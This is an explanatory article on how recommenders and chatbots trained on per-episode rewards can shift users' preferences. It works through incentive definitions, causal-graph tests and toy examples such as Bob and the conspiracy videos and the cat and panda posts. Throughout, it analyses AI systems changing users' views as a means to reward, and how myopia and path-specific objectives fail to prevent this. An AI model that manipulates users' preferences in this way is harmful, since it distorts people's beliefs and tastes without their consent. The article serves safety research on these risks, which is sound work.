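# Incidental and Incentivized Preference Shift Under Per-Episode Optimization

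## Changing users and systems trained one episode at a time

A recommender system is an algorithm that selects which items a user sees from a large set, such as posts, videos or news stories. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed and the YouTube homepage as examples. A chatbot writes replies to what a user types. Both adapt to what people want and can also change it. Someone who watches fitness videos for a year may come to care about fitness, and someone who talks a decision through with a chatbot may end up wanting something else. A preference shift is the difference between what a user comes to want with such a system and what they would have wanted without it.

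Companies train many of these systems on immediate feedback, such as whether the user clicked on a post or whether a rater liked a reply. This training doesn't reward a system for changing what the user will want next week, but the system may change it anyway. Researchers disagree about how much the lack of reward protects users.

### Policy, reward, episode and horizon

A video app that shows one clip at a time and a chatbot that answers one message at a time each have a *policy*, the rule for picking an action from what the system observes. The app observes a viewing history and picks a clip; the chatbot observes the conversation so far and picks a reply. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to raise. For the app, it might be 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not. For the chatbot, it might be a score for how much people would like the reply.

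An action can affect rewards that arrive long after it. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies by reward, therefore credits an action with a sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … (H terms in all)

Here r₀ is the reward that immediately follows the action, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The *horizon* H sets how many steps count. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a click ten steps away counts about a third as much as a click now. If γ = 0 or H = 1, only r₀ counts, and the training is *myopic*.

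An *episode* is the stretch of interaction over which training credits actions with reward, and the designer decides where it ends. For the app it could be one clip, one evening or one month. *RecoMind* (2025), a framework for training recommenders by reinforcement learning, uses sessions, which it defines as series of interactions that follow each other closely in time. For the chatbot the episode could be one reply or one conversation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that one can treat either every token (a word or piece of a word) or the whole reply as a step, so the same training run can have a horizon of several hundred steps or of one. From here on, "myopic" means that training credits an action only with reward from its own episode, however long that episode is.

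The user's life isn't divided into episodes. Someone who closes the app at night opens it the next morning with whatever tastes they picked up that evening. Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of horizon. The horizon can mark the end of the interaction, or it can be a window that moves along with a continuing interaction, so that at every step the system acts as if only H steps remained. A chatbot trained on single replies and then used for a long conversation has a moving window with H = 1. It optimizes each reply separately, even though the user is still influenced by all the earlier ones.

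### Click prediction and training on single replies

To recommend items by click prediction, a company records what users saw and clicked, fits a model that predicts the probability of a click, and shows the items with the highest predictions. Nobody specifies a horizon, but the effect is the same as reinforcement learning with H = 1 and the click as reward, because an item's rank depends only on its predicted click probability and not on anything that happens after the click. *RecoMind* describes traditional recommenders as greedy one-step models for this reason. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), of Google Research, say in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that most practical recommenders of any importance optimize myopically for individual users.

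Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare candidate replies to the same message, and developers use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. In the standard version, the score covers only the next reply. Carroll and colleagues (2024) liken this to a bandit problem, in which the learner is rewarded for each choice and no choice changes the next one. They contrast it with a variant in which a user rates every reply in a conversation and training maximizes the sum of the ratings. This variant would have a longer horizon, but as of 2024 they did not know of it being common practice.

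Giving a model a longer user history as input does not lengthen the horizon over which it is optimized. The social network X published its feed code in 2026, and according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the model in it estimates relevance from a user's past likes, replies and shares. A click predictor could take ten years of such history as input and still be scored only on the next click.

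The metric, however, matters a great deal. According to Carroll and colleagues (2024), YouTube in 2016 picked videos one at a time but scored each by the watch time of the whole session, which makes the session the episode. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) still lists click-through rate as a widely used measure, but reports that the industry increasingly works on retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, a goal that extends beyond a single session. So "per-episode" describes a training setup, and one has to check a product's setup before applying the label to it.

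### What counts as a preference

"Preference" here covers tastes, and also the beliefs and moods that alter how a user evaluates what the system offers. The definition is broad because the training data records the same click whether the user loves the subject, has a false belief about what lies behind the headline, or is angry. Carroll and colleagues (2024) use the term "cognitive state" for everything in a person that affects their evaluations. They grant that calling all of this preference can sound odd, because a user who turns down a second breakfast has hardly changed preferences. But existing methods of learning from feedback do not separate satiation, belief and taste, so a system trained by them will respond to all three alike.

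Clicks are also weak evidence of what users want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, observe that platforms infer what users want from what they do, although many users seem to regret the time they spend there. A change in clicks may therefore reflect no change in wants. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) gives the example of someone who discovers a YouTube channel and then clicks on its next videos. That person has learned that the channel exists and may want exactly what they wanted before. A commenter on the post doubted that gaining information can be separated from changing preferences, and asked which of the two a disagreement about abortion would involve. The broad usage does not require this distinction, but it includes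 some changes that many people would call mere information.

### A shift from what?

How far an app has shifted a user's preferences depends on the baseline. Suppose that politics makes up 30% of what a user wants to watch in January and 50% in December, after an autumn election. Without the app, the December figure would have been 45%, and with an app that showed clips at random, it would have been 40%. The app has then shifted the user's preferences by 20 percentage points relative to January, 5 relative to no app, and 10 relative to random clips.

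The user's past preferences are the easiest baseline to get data for, but measuring shift against them also attributes to the system changes caused by elections, new jobs and aging. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this baseline as one measure of unwanted shift in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* and called it very crude. A recommender that only minimized this measure would act to keep users' preferences from changing.

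If the question is what the system caused, the better comparison is with no system at all. Carroll and colleagues (2024) define influence this way. They imagine a policy, π_noop, that always does nothing, and follow the user's cognitive state θ from step to step. A policy π influences the user if

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop),

in other words, if the probabilities of the various paths differ from what they would be under inaction. The definition is clean, but "doing nothing" is hard to pin down for a feed, which has to show something. In an example about clickbait the same researchers let ordinary news, of the sort a feed ranked by upvotes might serve, stand in for inaction, and they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

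A random recommender is a more practical substitute. Carroll and colleagues (2022) would ideally compare real users with people who could survey all content and choose freely among it. Since no such people exist, they use random recommendations, which at least keep the policy from influencing what users see. Their simulation represents each preference as a direction on a circle and starts a group of users close together. The group drifted slowly one way under random recommendations, but recommenders trained on engagement pushed it the other way. Comparing users with their past selves would therefore understate the trained recommenders' effect, because it leaves out the drift they had to overcome. A random baseline does not work for chatbots, because random replies are just noise. The comparison there has to be with no chatbot, or with whatever source of advice the person would have used instead.

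None of these baselines separates good shifts from bad ones, and a good tutor shifts preferences too.

### Russell's claim and the objection to it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, did much to spread the worry about recommenders with his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) summarizes the book's wider thesis that a machine optimizing a fixed reward function will end up misaligned, because nobody can write every goal and exception into the function. Russell's present-day example is social media, where designers typically build content-selection algorithms to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. In the passage that zdgroff quotes, Russell argues that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to find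 items the user already likes. He says that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so the algorithm learns to make users more extreme. Among the consequences he lists are the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union.

An app could get more clicks by making a user's interests more predictable. Suppose a user wants politics half the time and sport the other half, and the app cannot tell which. Its best clip gets 0.5 clicks on average. If the user comes to want politics nine times out of ten, the best clip gets 0.9. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) make a closely related argument about accuracy in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*: a recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve its predictions or make its users easier to predict, which may include driving away the unpredictable ones.

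But the extra 0.4 of a click comes from *later* clips. Whether the user clicks on the clip that changes them depends on their preferences before the change. Training therefore rewards a system for changing the user only if it credits the system with later clicks, which it does not do for a plain click predictor.

An example from Carroll and colleagues (2024) shows exactly how the outcome depends on the optimization horizon. Bob dislikes conspiracy videos. Leaving him alone gives a reward of 10 per step, and showing him a first conspiracy video gives −100. That video also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further video gives 100 as long as they continue without a break. Over H steps, leaving Bob alone yields 10H and constant exposure yields −100 + 100(H − 1). The totals are 10 and −100 for one step, 20 and 0 for two, and 30 and 100 for three. A system that optimizes over one or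 two steps therefore leaves Bob alone, while one that optimizes over three or more converts him.

So the kind of learner matters. A commenter on the forum post became more worried because a Facebook experiment had tuned notifications with deep Q-learning, which can take later rewards into account, when a bandit algorithm might have sufficed. Carroll et al. (2022), a later paper that Russell co-wrote, also attributes the direct incentive to shift preferences to systems trained over long horizons, and describes recommenders as traditionally myopic.

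zdgroff had a separate, empirical doubt. Making people more predictable is hard, and any gain from it would probably be small next to the gain from showing them what they would already click on. The evidence from real platforms has not resolved this. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, call the evidence for such effects mixed and complain that almost every paper defines them differently. Russell's passage is best read as an argument about what the optimal policy would be for a system that counts later clicks. As a report on the click predictors of 2019 it lacks support.

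If the incentive to change users lies in later rewards, a designer can remove it by cutting those rewards out, which is the argument for myopia. Krueger and colleagues suggest that making a learner myopic (γ = 0) can hide the incentive from it while leaving the incentive in the environment, because training doesn't account for how the learner's actions affect the users it meets later. This appeals to designers because they don't have to list the ways of manipulating people in advance or measure anyone's preferences.

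In a footnote, though, Krueger and colleagues add that removing the incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it, so the behaviour may still occur incidentally. They mostly welcome this, because good arguments and evidence also change minds. A commenter in the forum discussion raised a less welcome case, guessing that even if extreme political content did nothing to make people predictable, training would still select a model that shows it, because it also gets immediate clicks. A myopic recommender would then show an extreme clip each day for that day's click, and the user might drift as Russell feared, even though the drift itself earned no reward. This leaves open how much of the change in users would remain once it is no longer rewarded.

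## Incentivized shift: changing the user as a means to reward

Measuring how much a user would still change when the change earns no reward requires a criterion for whether it earns any. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) provides one with two conditions, illustrated by a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and cares about students' test results. A variable meets the first condition if the lecturer would gain by setting it at will, and the second if the lecturer's actual decision can affect it. Attendance meets both, because putting the lecture online changes who turns up, and turning up affects test results. Student illness meets only the first, because the lecturer would like to eliminate it but has no means of doing so. Reviews of the lecturer's latest paper meet neither, since they have no bearing on test results and the decision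 about the lecture can't change them.

An earlier definition of an incentive required only that an outcome be useful to the system, not that the system be able to influence it. Under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so. Requiring influence also matters for recommenders. A user's tastes on opening an app affect the clicks, but no post can change those tastes retroactively. Posts can influence the tastes the user has on closing the app, but whether these are useful to the system depends on which rewards count, and therefore on the horizon.

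### The instrumental control incentive

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) call the refined version an *instrumental control incentive*. A system has this incentive on a variable X if its decision affects its reward through X. The incentive is "instrumental" because controlling X is a means of getting reward.

To make this exact, they describe the situation as a causal model, in which each variable is determined by its direct causes and random noise. D is the system's decision, which can be a single post or a whole policy. U is the total reward that counts. X can be any other variable in the model, and here it is the user's preferences. X_d is the value X would have taken if the system had decided d instead. U_{X_d} is the reward if the system kept its actual decision and only X changed, to X_d. In that case, the user would see the same posts as before but hold the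 opinions that other posts would have produced.

There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy π\*, some alternative decision d gives

E_{π\*}[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_{π\*}[U | pa],

where pa stands for what the system observes before it decides. If swapping X changes the expected reward, then part of the decision's effect on reward runs through X.

In the conspiracy example from Carroll and colleagues (2024), leaving Bob alone gives a reward of 10 per step, the first conspiracy video gives −100, and each later one gives 100. If the system stops showing the videos to a converted Bob, he rates that step at −100 and then returns to his old views. We assume the system fixes its plan for all the counted steps at the start, and we write X for Bob's views from the end of the first step onwards. The last column below keeps the best plan but gives Bob the views he would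 have had under the opposite plan.

| Steps counted | Best plan | Reward | Reward with Bob's later views swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave him alone | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Leave him alone | 20 | −90 |
| 3 | Conspiracy videos throughout | 100 | −300 |

With three steps, the plan works only because Bob's views change. If he kept his old views, he would rate each of the three videos at −100. With one step, keeping his old views would make no difference, because reward stops being counted before his new views can affect it. There is therefore an incentive to control Bob's views only in the three-step case.

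In the two-step case, the best plan leaves Bob's views unchanged, but they still meet the definition of an instrumental control incentive, because if he had become a conspiracy theorist in the meantime, leaving him alone would have yielded 10 − 100 = −90 instead of 20. His views are a means to reward here too, but the reward is higher if they stay the same. An instrumental control incentive on preferences therefore does not by itself mean that the optimal policy will change them. For an incentivized shift, the change must also raise the reward. The absence of such an incentive does rule out an incentivized shift, because no policy can gain by shifting preferences that do not affect its reward.

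### The path test

The formula requires probabilities and payoffs that nobody has for a real platform. The graph test requires only a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path

D → … → X → … → U,

that is, a chain of arrows from the decision through X to a reward that counts.

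The first half of the proof covers diagrams with no path from D through X to U. If no path leads from D to X, X_d equals X for every d. If no path leads from X to U, changing X does not change U. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal. The second half gives a way to choose numbers for any diagram with such a path so that the two sides differ. A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible. The argument for myopia relies on a missing path, which rules out an incentive whatever the numbers are.

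In their diagram of a recommender, posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions. The second route passes the test. In their example, a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong emotions could raise the click rate.

They propose to cut this route by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's *original* opinions, rather than for actual clicks. The arrow from posts to influenced opinions stays, but no arrow leads from influenced opinions to the reward. This works only if the model correctly predicts what the user would have clicked on before seeing the other posts, so they suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the platform showed it alone. On a platform where people scroll through dozens of posts in a session, this would make most of the data unusable.

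They acknowledge limits to their method. It requires knowing the causal relationships, and diagrams handle relationships that change over time poorly. A diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is. It looks the same whether a shift in the user's opinions adds a thousandth of a click or doubles the click rate. zdgroff doubted Russell's claim on the grounds that the gain from making people more predictable is probably small, and the path test cannot settle whether it is.

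### The same graph with a long and a short objective

Myopia cuts the path at a different place. In the video app example, let θ₀ be the viewer's initial preferences, a₀ the first clip and r₀ its reward. After that clip, the viewer's preferences are θ₁, the next clip is a₁, its reward is r₁, and so on. Each reward depends on the clip and the viewer's preferences at that moment, so arrows run from a₀ and θ₀ to r₀, and from a₁ and θ₁ to r₁. The clip also affects the viewer, so an arrow runs from a₀ to θ₁. Preferences carry over from one step to the next, so an arrow runs from θ₁ to θ₂.

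If training credits the first clip with the whole month's rewards, every r in the diagram counts. The paths a₀ → θ₁ → r₁ and a₀ → θ₁ → θ₂ → r₂ then both pass the test. Each further step adds another path, because a lasting change in taste can raise the reward at every later step.

Now suppose the episode is a single clip. The arrows are unchanged, so the clip still affects the viewer's preferences, and those preferences still affect the next click. But r₀ is now the only reward that counts for a₀, and no path from a₀ to r₀ goes through θ₁.

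Training still uses r₁, but credits it to the second clip, a₁, which the app picks after θ₁ is settled. The choice of a₁ therefore cannot affect the viewer's preferences θ₁, even though they influence the reward. The app can still observe signs of θ₁ in the viewing history and pick a₁ to suit it. A myopic system can thus follow every change in a user's taste without ever gaining from having caused one.

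If the episode is a whole evening, the same diagram applies with evenings in place of clips. No counted path then runs through the viewer's preferences at the end of the evening, but paths through their preferences at nine o'clock may still reach a reward at ten.

### Cats and pandas

A recommender chooses a sequence of five posts. At the bottom of each page, the user sees a link to the next post and either clicks it or leaves the site. Users click a link to a cat post 50% of the time. They click a link to a panda post only 40% of the time, but reading one makes them so fond of pandas that they click every panda link after it.

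If all five links are about cats, the user reaches the second link with probability 0.5, the third with probability 0.25, and so on. The expected number of clicks is

0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97.

If all five posts are about pandas, 60% of users leave immediately and the remaining 40% click on everything, which gives an expected 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 clicks. Opening with one cat post before switching to pandas gives 0.5 × (1 + 0.4 × 4) = 1.3. A system that maximizes clicks over the whole sequence therefore shows pandas from the start.

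A policy judged post by post compares 0.5 with 0.4 and picks a cat. Clicking on the cat link doesn't change the user's opinion of pandas, so the policy picks cats all five times and gets about half the clicks it could have had. This would happen even if the company's model predicted the conversion to pandas perfectly, because the resulting clicks don't enter into the comparison. Myopia in this sense concerns what counts as reward, so a myopic system may still predict the future accurately.

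The protection also fails if the site looks just one post further ahead. Over two posts, cats give 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 clicks on average and pandas give 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the site would choose pandas. The gap grows with more posts, because cat posts never bring more than one click in total on average, however many the site shows, while each additional panda post brings another 0.4.

Rewarding predicted clicks from original opinions, as Everitt and colleagues propose, also leads the system to show cats here, because a model of those opinions gives every panda link a 0.4 chance of a click. The two remedies lead to different behavior if the user comes to love pandas after a trip to the zoo. The post-by-post policy learns the new taste and shows pandas, while the policy tied to original opinions keeps showing cats until someone updates the model. Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that such objectives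 can entrench whatever a person wanted when the developers learned the reward, even if the person later changes their mind for good reasons.

### When a long horizon makes changing the user optimal

In both examples, the system gives up some reward now to change the user in a way that brings more reward later. With Bob, it gives up 110 (the 10 forgone plus the 100 lost) and gains 90 in each later step, so it needs two later steps to make up the loss. If the interaction never ends, whether the change is worthwhile depends on the discount factor γ. The later gains add up to 90γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 110 when γ is above 0.55 and reaches 810 at γ = 0.9.

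Carroll and colleagues (2024) prove a general version, their Theorem 1. The setting is a finite world without randomness in which the user has two possible cognitive states, the original one and an influenced one. The system can bring about the influenced state by taking a certain action at a point that it is able to reach, and after that there is no way back. Write r̄ for the average reward per step over an endless interaction. If some policy satisfies

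r̄(after the influence) − r̄(best policy that never influences) > ε

for some positive ε, then every policy that is optimal over a sufficiently long horizon influences the user.

The proof compares the total reward of a policy that influences the user with that of policies that don't. In a finite world without randomness, any fixed policy eventually repeats a cycle, so its long-run average reward is well defined. The steps taken to reach the influence action, and any reward lost during them, don't affect this average. The influencing policy therefore averages over ε more reward per step than any policy that doesn't influence the user, and its growing lead eventually outweighs the initial loss. Because there are only finitely many of these other policies, there is a single horizon beyond which the influencing policy earns more total reward than any of them.

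The theorem covers neither example, because Bob returns to his old views when the videos stop and the panda reader clicks at random, although the same kind of arithmetic determines the outcome in both. The theorem also doesn't specify how long "sufficiently long" is. With a high cost and a small ε, it could be thousands of steps, more than any company optimizes over.

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence when all its optimal policies influence the user relative to inaction. This definition is broader than that of an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. In the theorem, the higher average could come from the user's new preferences or from a new situation that the same action leads to. The preference change is the means to the higher average only in the first case. This ambiguity doesn't arise in the cases of Bob and the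 pandas, because only the user changes.

This incentive doesn't depend on the change being bad. Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same payoffs as the conspiracy example. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. A trainer with a horizon of three will nudge her, while a trainer with a horizon of one will leave her on the couch. Many people would want the opposite horizon for Diana from the one they would want for Bob, even though the two cases are mathematically identical.

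### The argument for myopia

The case for training a system one episode at a time can now be put as an argument with three premises:

1. Training credits an action only with reward from its own episode.
2. A change in the user's preferences affects reward only after the episode in which the system causes it.
3. Nothing other than this training selects the policy.

Therefore no optimal policy gains anything by controlling what the user will want in the future.

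By premise 1, every path from an action to a reward ends at a reward in the same episode. By premise 2, none of these paths passes through the user's changed preferences. The path test therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on those preferences, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. Premise 3 is needed because the test applies to one objective at a time. Without it, some other process might select policies for earning the later rewards that training leaves out.

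Each premise is a claim about a particular product and can be false. A plain click predictor meets premise 1, but a system trained on whether users come back next month does not. Premise 2 fails if a user's mind changes early enough in a long conversation to affect the rating at the end, and premise 3 may fail if a company keeps whichever version of its feed did best over a quarter.

The argument is simple but strong where its premises hold. It applies to very capable systems as well as crude ones, because it concerns what the best possible policy would gain. Carroll and colleagues (2024) add a supporting argument about learning. If a method of influencing people takes at least N steps, a system with a horizon shorter than N cannot complete it within the period over which it is optimized, so the system cannot learn it as a plan through training.

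However, this conclusion does not cover the incidental changes that Krueger and colleagues allow for. For example, five posts about cats might well make a reader fonder of cats. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about their definition of an instrumental control incentive. Every optimal policy may push a variable in one particular direction, but there is no such incentive if the variable leads to no reward.

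A myopic system won't necessarily avoid changing people. Suppose two clips each have a 50% chance of a click, but one leaves viewers unchanged and the other makes them distrust their doctors. Per-episode training gives neither clip an advantage. To make the system avoid causing distrust, a designer would have to add a penalty for it, and would again have to decide which changes in users are bad and how to measure them.

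The conclusion also leaves open what a myopic system does with preferences that already exist. Suppose a friend, not the app, has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. At a horizon of one, showing him another conspiracy video is worth 100 and leaving him alone is worth −100, so the optimal policy shows him the video. It does the same at every later step. In this model, Bob would return to his old views as soon as the videos stopped, so the app keeps him a conspiracy theorist. Compared with having no app, this is a large preference shift, even though all of the app's reward comes from views he already holds, not from maintaining them.

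## Incidental shift: predictable change that the objective does not count

In the footnote where Krueger and colleagues separate removing an incentive from prohibiting a behaviour, they add that a learner with no incentive to change people's preferences does not thereby have an incentive to preserve them. Suppose training scores each post by

click + λ × (change in the reader's preferences).

Training rewards changing readers if λ is positive and keeping them as they are if λ is negative. Myopic training corresponds to λ = 0, so the size of the change does not affect how posts are compared. Training then favors a post that gets slightly more clicks, even if that post greatly changes the reader.

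### The comparison with pollution

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and isn't included in the price. A factory that burns cheap coal gains nothing from the smoke over the town, and it would switch to a cleaner fuel if that cost less. But while coal is cheaper, anyone who knows the fuel prices can predict that the factory will produce smoke every day. Per-episode training similarly leaves out a reader's future tastes.

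The comparison does not extend to the remedy. Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the damage. A regulator can estimate the damage from pollution by what residents would pay for clean air, because breathing smoke doesn't make people like it. But a feed can change the preferences the regulator would use to make that estimate. Someone who has become a panda enthusiast might pay to stay one, although a year earlier they would have paid not to spend their evenings that way. The regulator would get different estimates for the same change depending on when they asked.

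A factory also gains no later sales from its smoke, whereas a site may get more clicks in later episodes from readers whose preferences it has changed. The company running the site may therefore have a commercial reason to start counting this effect.

### Undirected and systematic side effects

Suppose every clip on a video app moves a viewer's interest in politics up or down by one point, and the app always shows the clip with the highest chance of a click. If that clip raises interest half the time and lowers it half the time, the average change is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Individual viewers still change, but this side effect is *undirected* because knowing that the app maximizes clicks doesn't help anyone predict which way they will change.

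Now suppose that clips which raise interest in politics are the most clickable 70% of the time. Interest then rises by an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per clip. This side effect is *systematic* because the action with the highest immediate reward also tends to move the viewer in one direction, and these moves add up over a year of viewing. Training still does not reward political interest, but someone who knows which clips get clicks and how they affect people can predict the direction of the change.

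The size of a systematic effect depends on how strongly clicks and preference shifts are correlated across the available clips. If the two are independent, the most clickable clip shifts viewers' preferences by the same amount on average as a random clip. Viewers' preferences may still shift compared with not using the app. If every clip in the catalogue raises interest in politics, any recommender choosing among them will raise it, whatever its objective.

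Clicks and preference shifts may go together on real platforms. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes persuasive videos that users already prefer to click on before the videos have changed their minds. Krueger and colleagues cite an experiment by Pennycook and others in which exposure to a fake news story made people rate it as more accurate, and they presume that exposure also increases later interest in such stories. If fake stories also attract more clicks than true ones, a feed trained on clicks will systematically raise belief in them. But Carey's case is hypothetical, and the experiment tested only how exposure affects readers, not which stories a feed would pick.

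### Pandas at 0.6

On the site with cat and panda posts, raising the chance of a click on the first panda link from 40% to 60%, with everything else unchanged, is enough to produce a systematic effect.

A policy judged post by post now compares a click probability of 0.6 for a panda with 0.5 for a cat and picks the panda. Sixty percent of readers click, read the post and become fond of pandas, while the rest leave. For the second link, the policy compares 1.0 with 0.5 and picks a panda again, as it does for each of the remaining three. The site gets 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 clicks on average, against 0.97 from cats.

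A policy that maximizes clicks over all five posts does exactly the same.

| Chance of a click on the first panda link | Post-by-post policy | Readers changed | Five-post policy | Readers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Cats | 0% | Pandas | 40% |
| 0.6 | Pandas | 60% | Pandas | 60% |

Only the five-post policy gains from the change in readers' tastes. If readers saw the panda posts but had the tastes they would have had after cat posts, they would click each panda link with probability 0.6, and the five-post total would fall from 3.0 to 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + 0.6⁴ + 0.6⁵ ≈ 1.38. The post-by-post policy would lose nothing on its first choice, because readers decide whether to click the first link before reading about any pandas. The same change is therefore incentivized under the five-post objective and incidental under the post-by-post objective.

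The site gets extra clicks from its new panda lovers under both policies, but post-by-post training credits those clicks to the later posts. A shift "earns no reward" if training credits none of the resulting reward to the action that caused the shift.

Whether myopia makes a difference depends on the first click chance, p. Starting with pandas brings 5p clicks over five posts, so the five-post policy picks them when 5p is more than 0.97, or p is above about 0.19. The post-by-post policy picks them only when p is above 0.5. Between 0.19 and 0.5, myopia therefore prevents a change in readers that a longer horizon would cause. Above 0.5, it doesn't prevent the change, because both policies pick pandas.

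At p = 0.6, the post-by-post policy would return to cats only if the score included a penalty for shifting preferences. Under the score from the start of this section, with a change of 1 for each reader who becomes fond of pandas, the first panda post is worth 0.6 + 0.6λ. That is less than 0.5 only if λ is below −1/6, which means a penalty of more than a sixth of a click for each new panda lover.

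Someone measuring the effect on this site could easily overstate it. Everyone still reading at the second post loves pandas, but 40% of the original readers left without changing. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a change in who uses a system from a change in what a given user is interested in. Both occur here, but only the change in a user's interests is a preference shift.

### The impact incentive

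The post-by-post policy gains nothing from the reader's new tastes, so the pandas at 0.6 are not a case of an instrumental control incentive. Carey defines a wider notion, the *impact incentive*, which depends on what optimal policies do to a variable, regardless of why they do it.

Let W be the variable, here the reader's preferences. W_π is the value it takes under a policy π, and W_π′ is the value it takes under a baseline policy π′, with the same chance events in both cases. Let δ be a measure of the distance between two values, and c a positive threshold. There is an impact incentive on W relative to π′ if every optimal policy π satisfies

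E[δ(W_π, W_π′)] > c.

On the panda site, let W be 1 if the reader ends up fond of pandas and 0 if not, and let δ be the absolute difference between two values of W. The baseline policy shows only cats. When the first panda link has a click chance of 0.6, the optimal post-by-post policy changes 60% of readers and the baseline changes none, so the expected distance is 0.6 and there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 0.6. When the click chance is 0.4, the optimal policy also shows only cats, so the distance is 0 and there is no impact incentive.

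The baseline matters as much here as in measuring preference shift. If the baseline is human editors who would have filled the site with pandas anyway, the distance is 0 even at 0.6.

Impact incentives do not always coincide with systematic side effects. A distance has no sign, so a policy that makes half its viewers more political and half less political can have an impact incentive even though its average effect is zero. Finding the direction requires comparing averages, E[W_π] − E[W_π′]. The definition also requires that *every* optimal policy has the effect. If two clips are equally likely to get a click and only one makes viewers distrust their doctors, one optimal policy never shows that clip, so there is no impact incentive relative to harmless clips. A trained app might still show the harmful clip half the time.

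Carey also proves a graph test for impact incentives. A diagram allows an impact incentive on W if and only if arrows lead from the decision to W and also from the decision to a reward that counts:

D → … → W and D → … → U.

The distance can be nonzero even if no path leads from W to the reward. If no path leads from the decision to W, then W is the same under every policy and the distance is always 0. If no path leads from the decision to a reward, all policies earn the same, so the baseline is itself optimal and the distance is again 0. For any diagram with both paths, Carey constructs an example where the distance is not 0. The decision is 0 or 1, that number is passed along both paths, and the baseline picks 0. The only optimal choice is 1, which also sets W to 1.

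In the video app diagram, shortening the episode to one clip leaves both a₀ → θ₁, the first clip's effect on the viewer's later preferences, and a₀ → r₀, its effect on the immediate reward. The graph test can therefore rule out instrumental control incentives on future preferences for a myopic system, but it can't rule out impact incentives unless the system's clips have no effect on viewers at all. This doesn't mean that every myopic system has an impact incentive, since the pandas at 0.4 have the same diagram and leave readers' preferences unchanged.

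### When removing the incentive is enough

Whether a designer should worry about the remaining side effects depends on how people react to influence that nothing aimed at them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, state this as a condition on the part of the world in question. They use three terms:

- *Subtle*: it is hard to specify a reward for this part of the world.
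- *Manipulable*: actions aimed at it can easily have bad results.
- *Stable*: actions not aimed at it are unlikely to have bad results.

A part of the world is called "delicate" if it is both subtle and manipulable. The main example is a person's political beliefs, which are subtle because there may be no agreed ranking of them from worse to better, and it may be wrong for a company to write one into its software. An asset's price can be subtle for a different reason: the law may forbid a trading system to pursue a particular price, even if the designer knows exactly what the asset should cost.

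If political beliefs are subtle, nobody can write a reward that makes a recommender influence them well, and a recommender that gains by influencing them is dangerous if they are manipulable. Designers can remove the incentive, but the recommender will still influence beliefs through what it shows for other reasons. This is safe only if the remaining influence is unlikely to do harm, that is, if beliefs are stable.

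Farquhar and colleagues use a puzzle box to illustrate how something can be both manipulable and stable. The box opens easily for someone who presses the right spots, but stays shut when a person fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They also give an example from computer security. Making a user type a command to delete a repository protects against accidents but not against an intruder, while requiring a secret password protects against both. Removing incentives works best for things that can survive accidents but not attacks.

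Their own method scores an action only by its effects on reward that do not run through the delicate part. It calculates the reward as if that part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour. In their simplest test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short way. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and gets 10. The agent takes the long way when rewards are calculated as if the person were still on the path.

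The agent still takes advantage of accidents. If it moves randomly 10% of the time, it will occasionally push the person in by mistake and then take the short way. The researchers consider this responsiveness desirable in many cases. A post-by-post policy likewise adapts to a reader's new love of pandas.

Accidents are rare in this test. Suppose instead that the long way runs along a ledge so narrow that the agent knocks the person into the river whenever it passes. The modified objective would still favour the long way, because it calculates the reward as if the person had stayed put. The agent would knock the person into the river every time, even though it would gain nothing from doing so.

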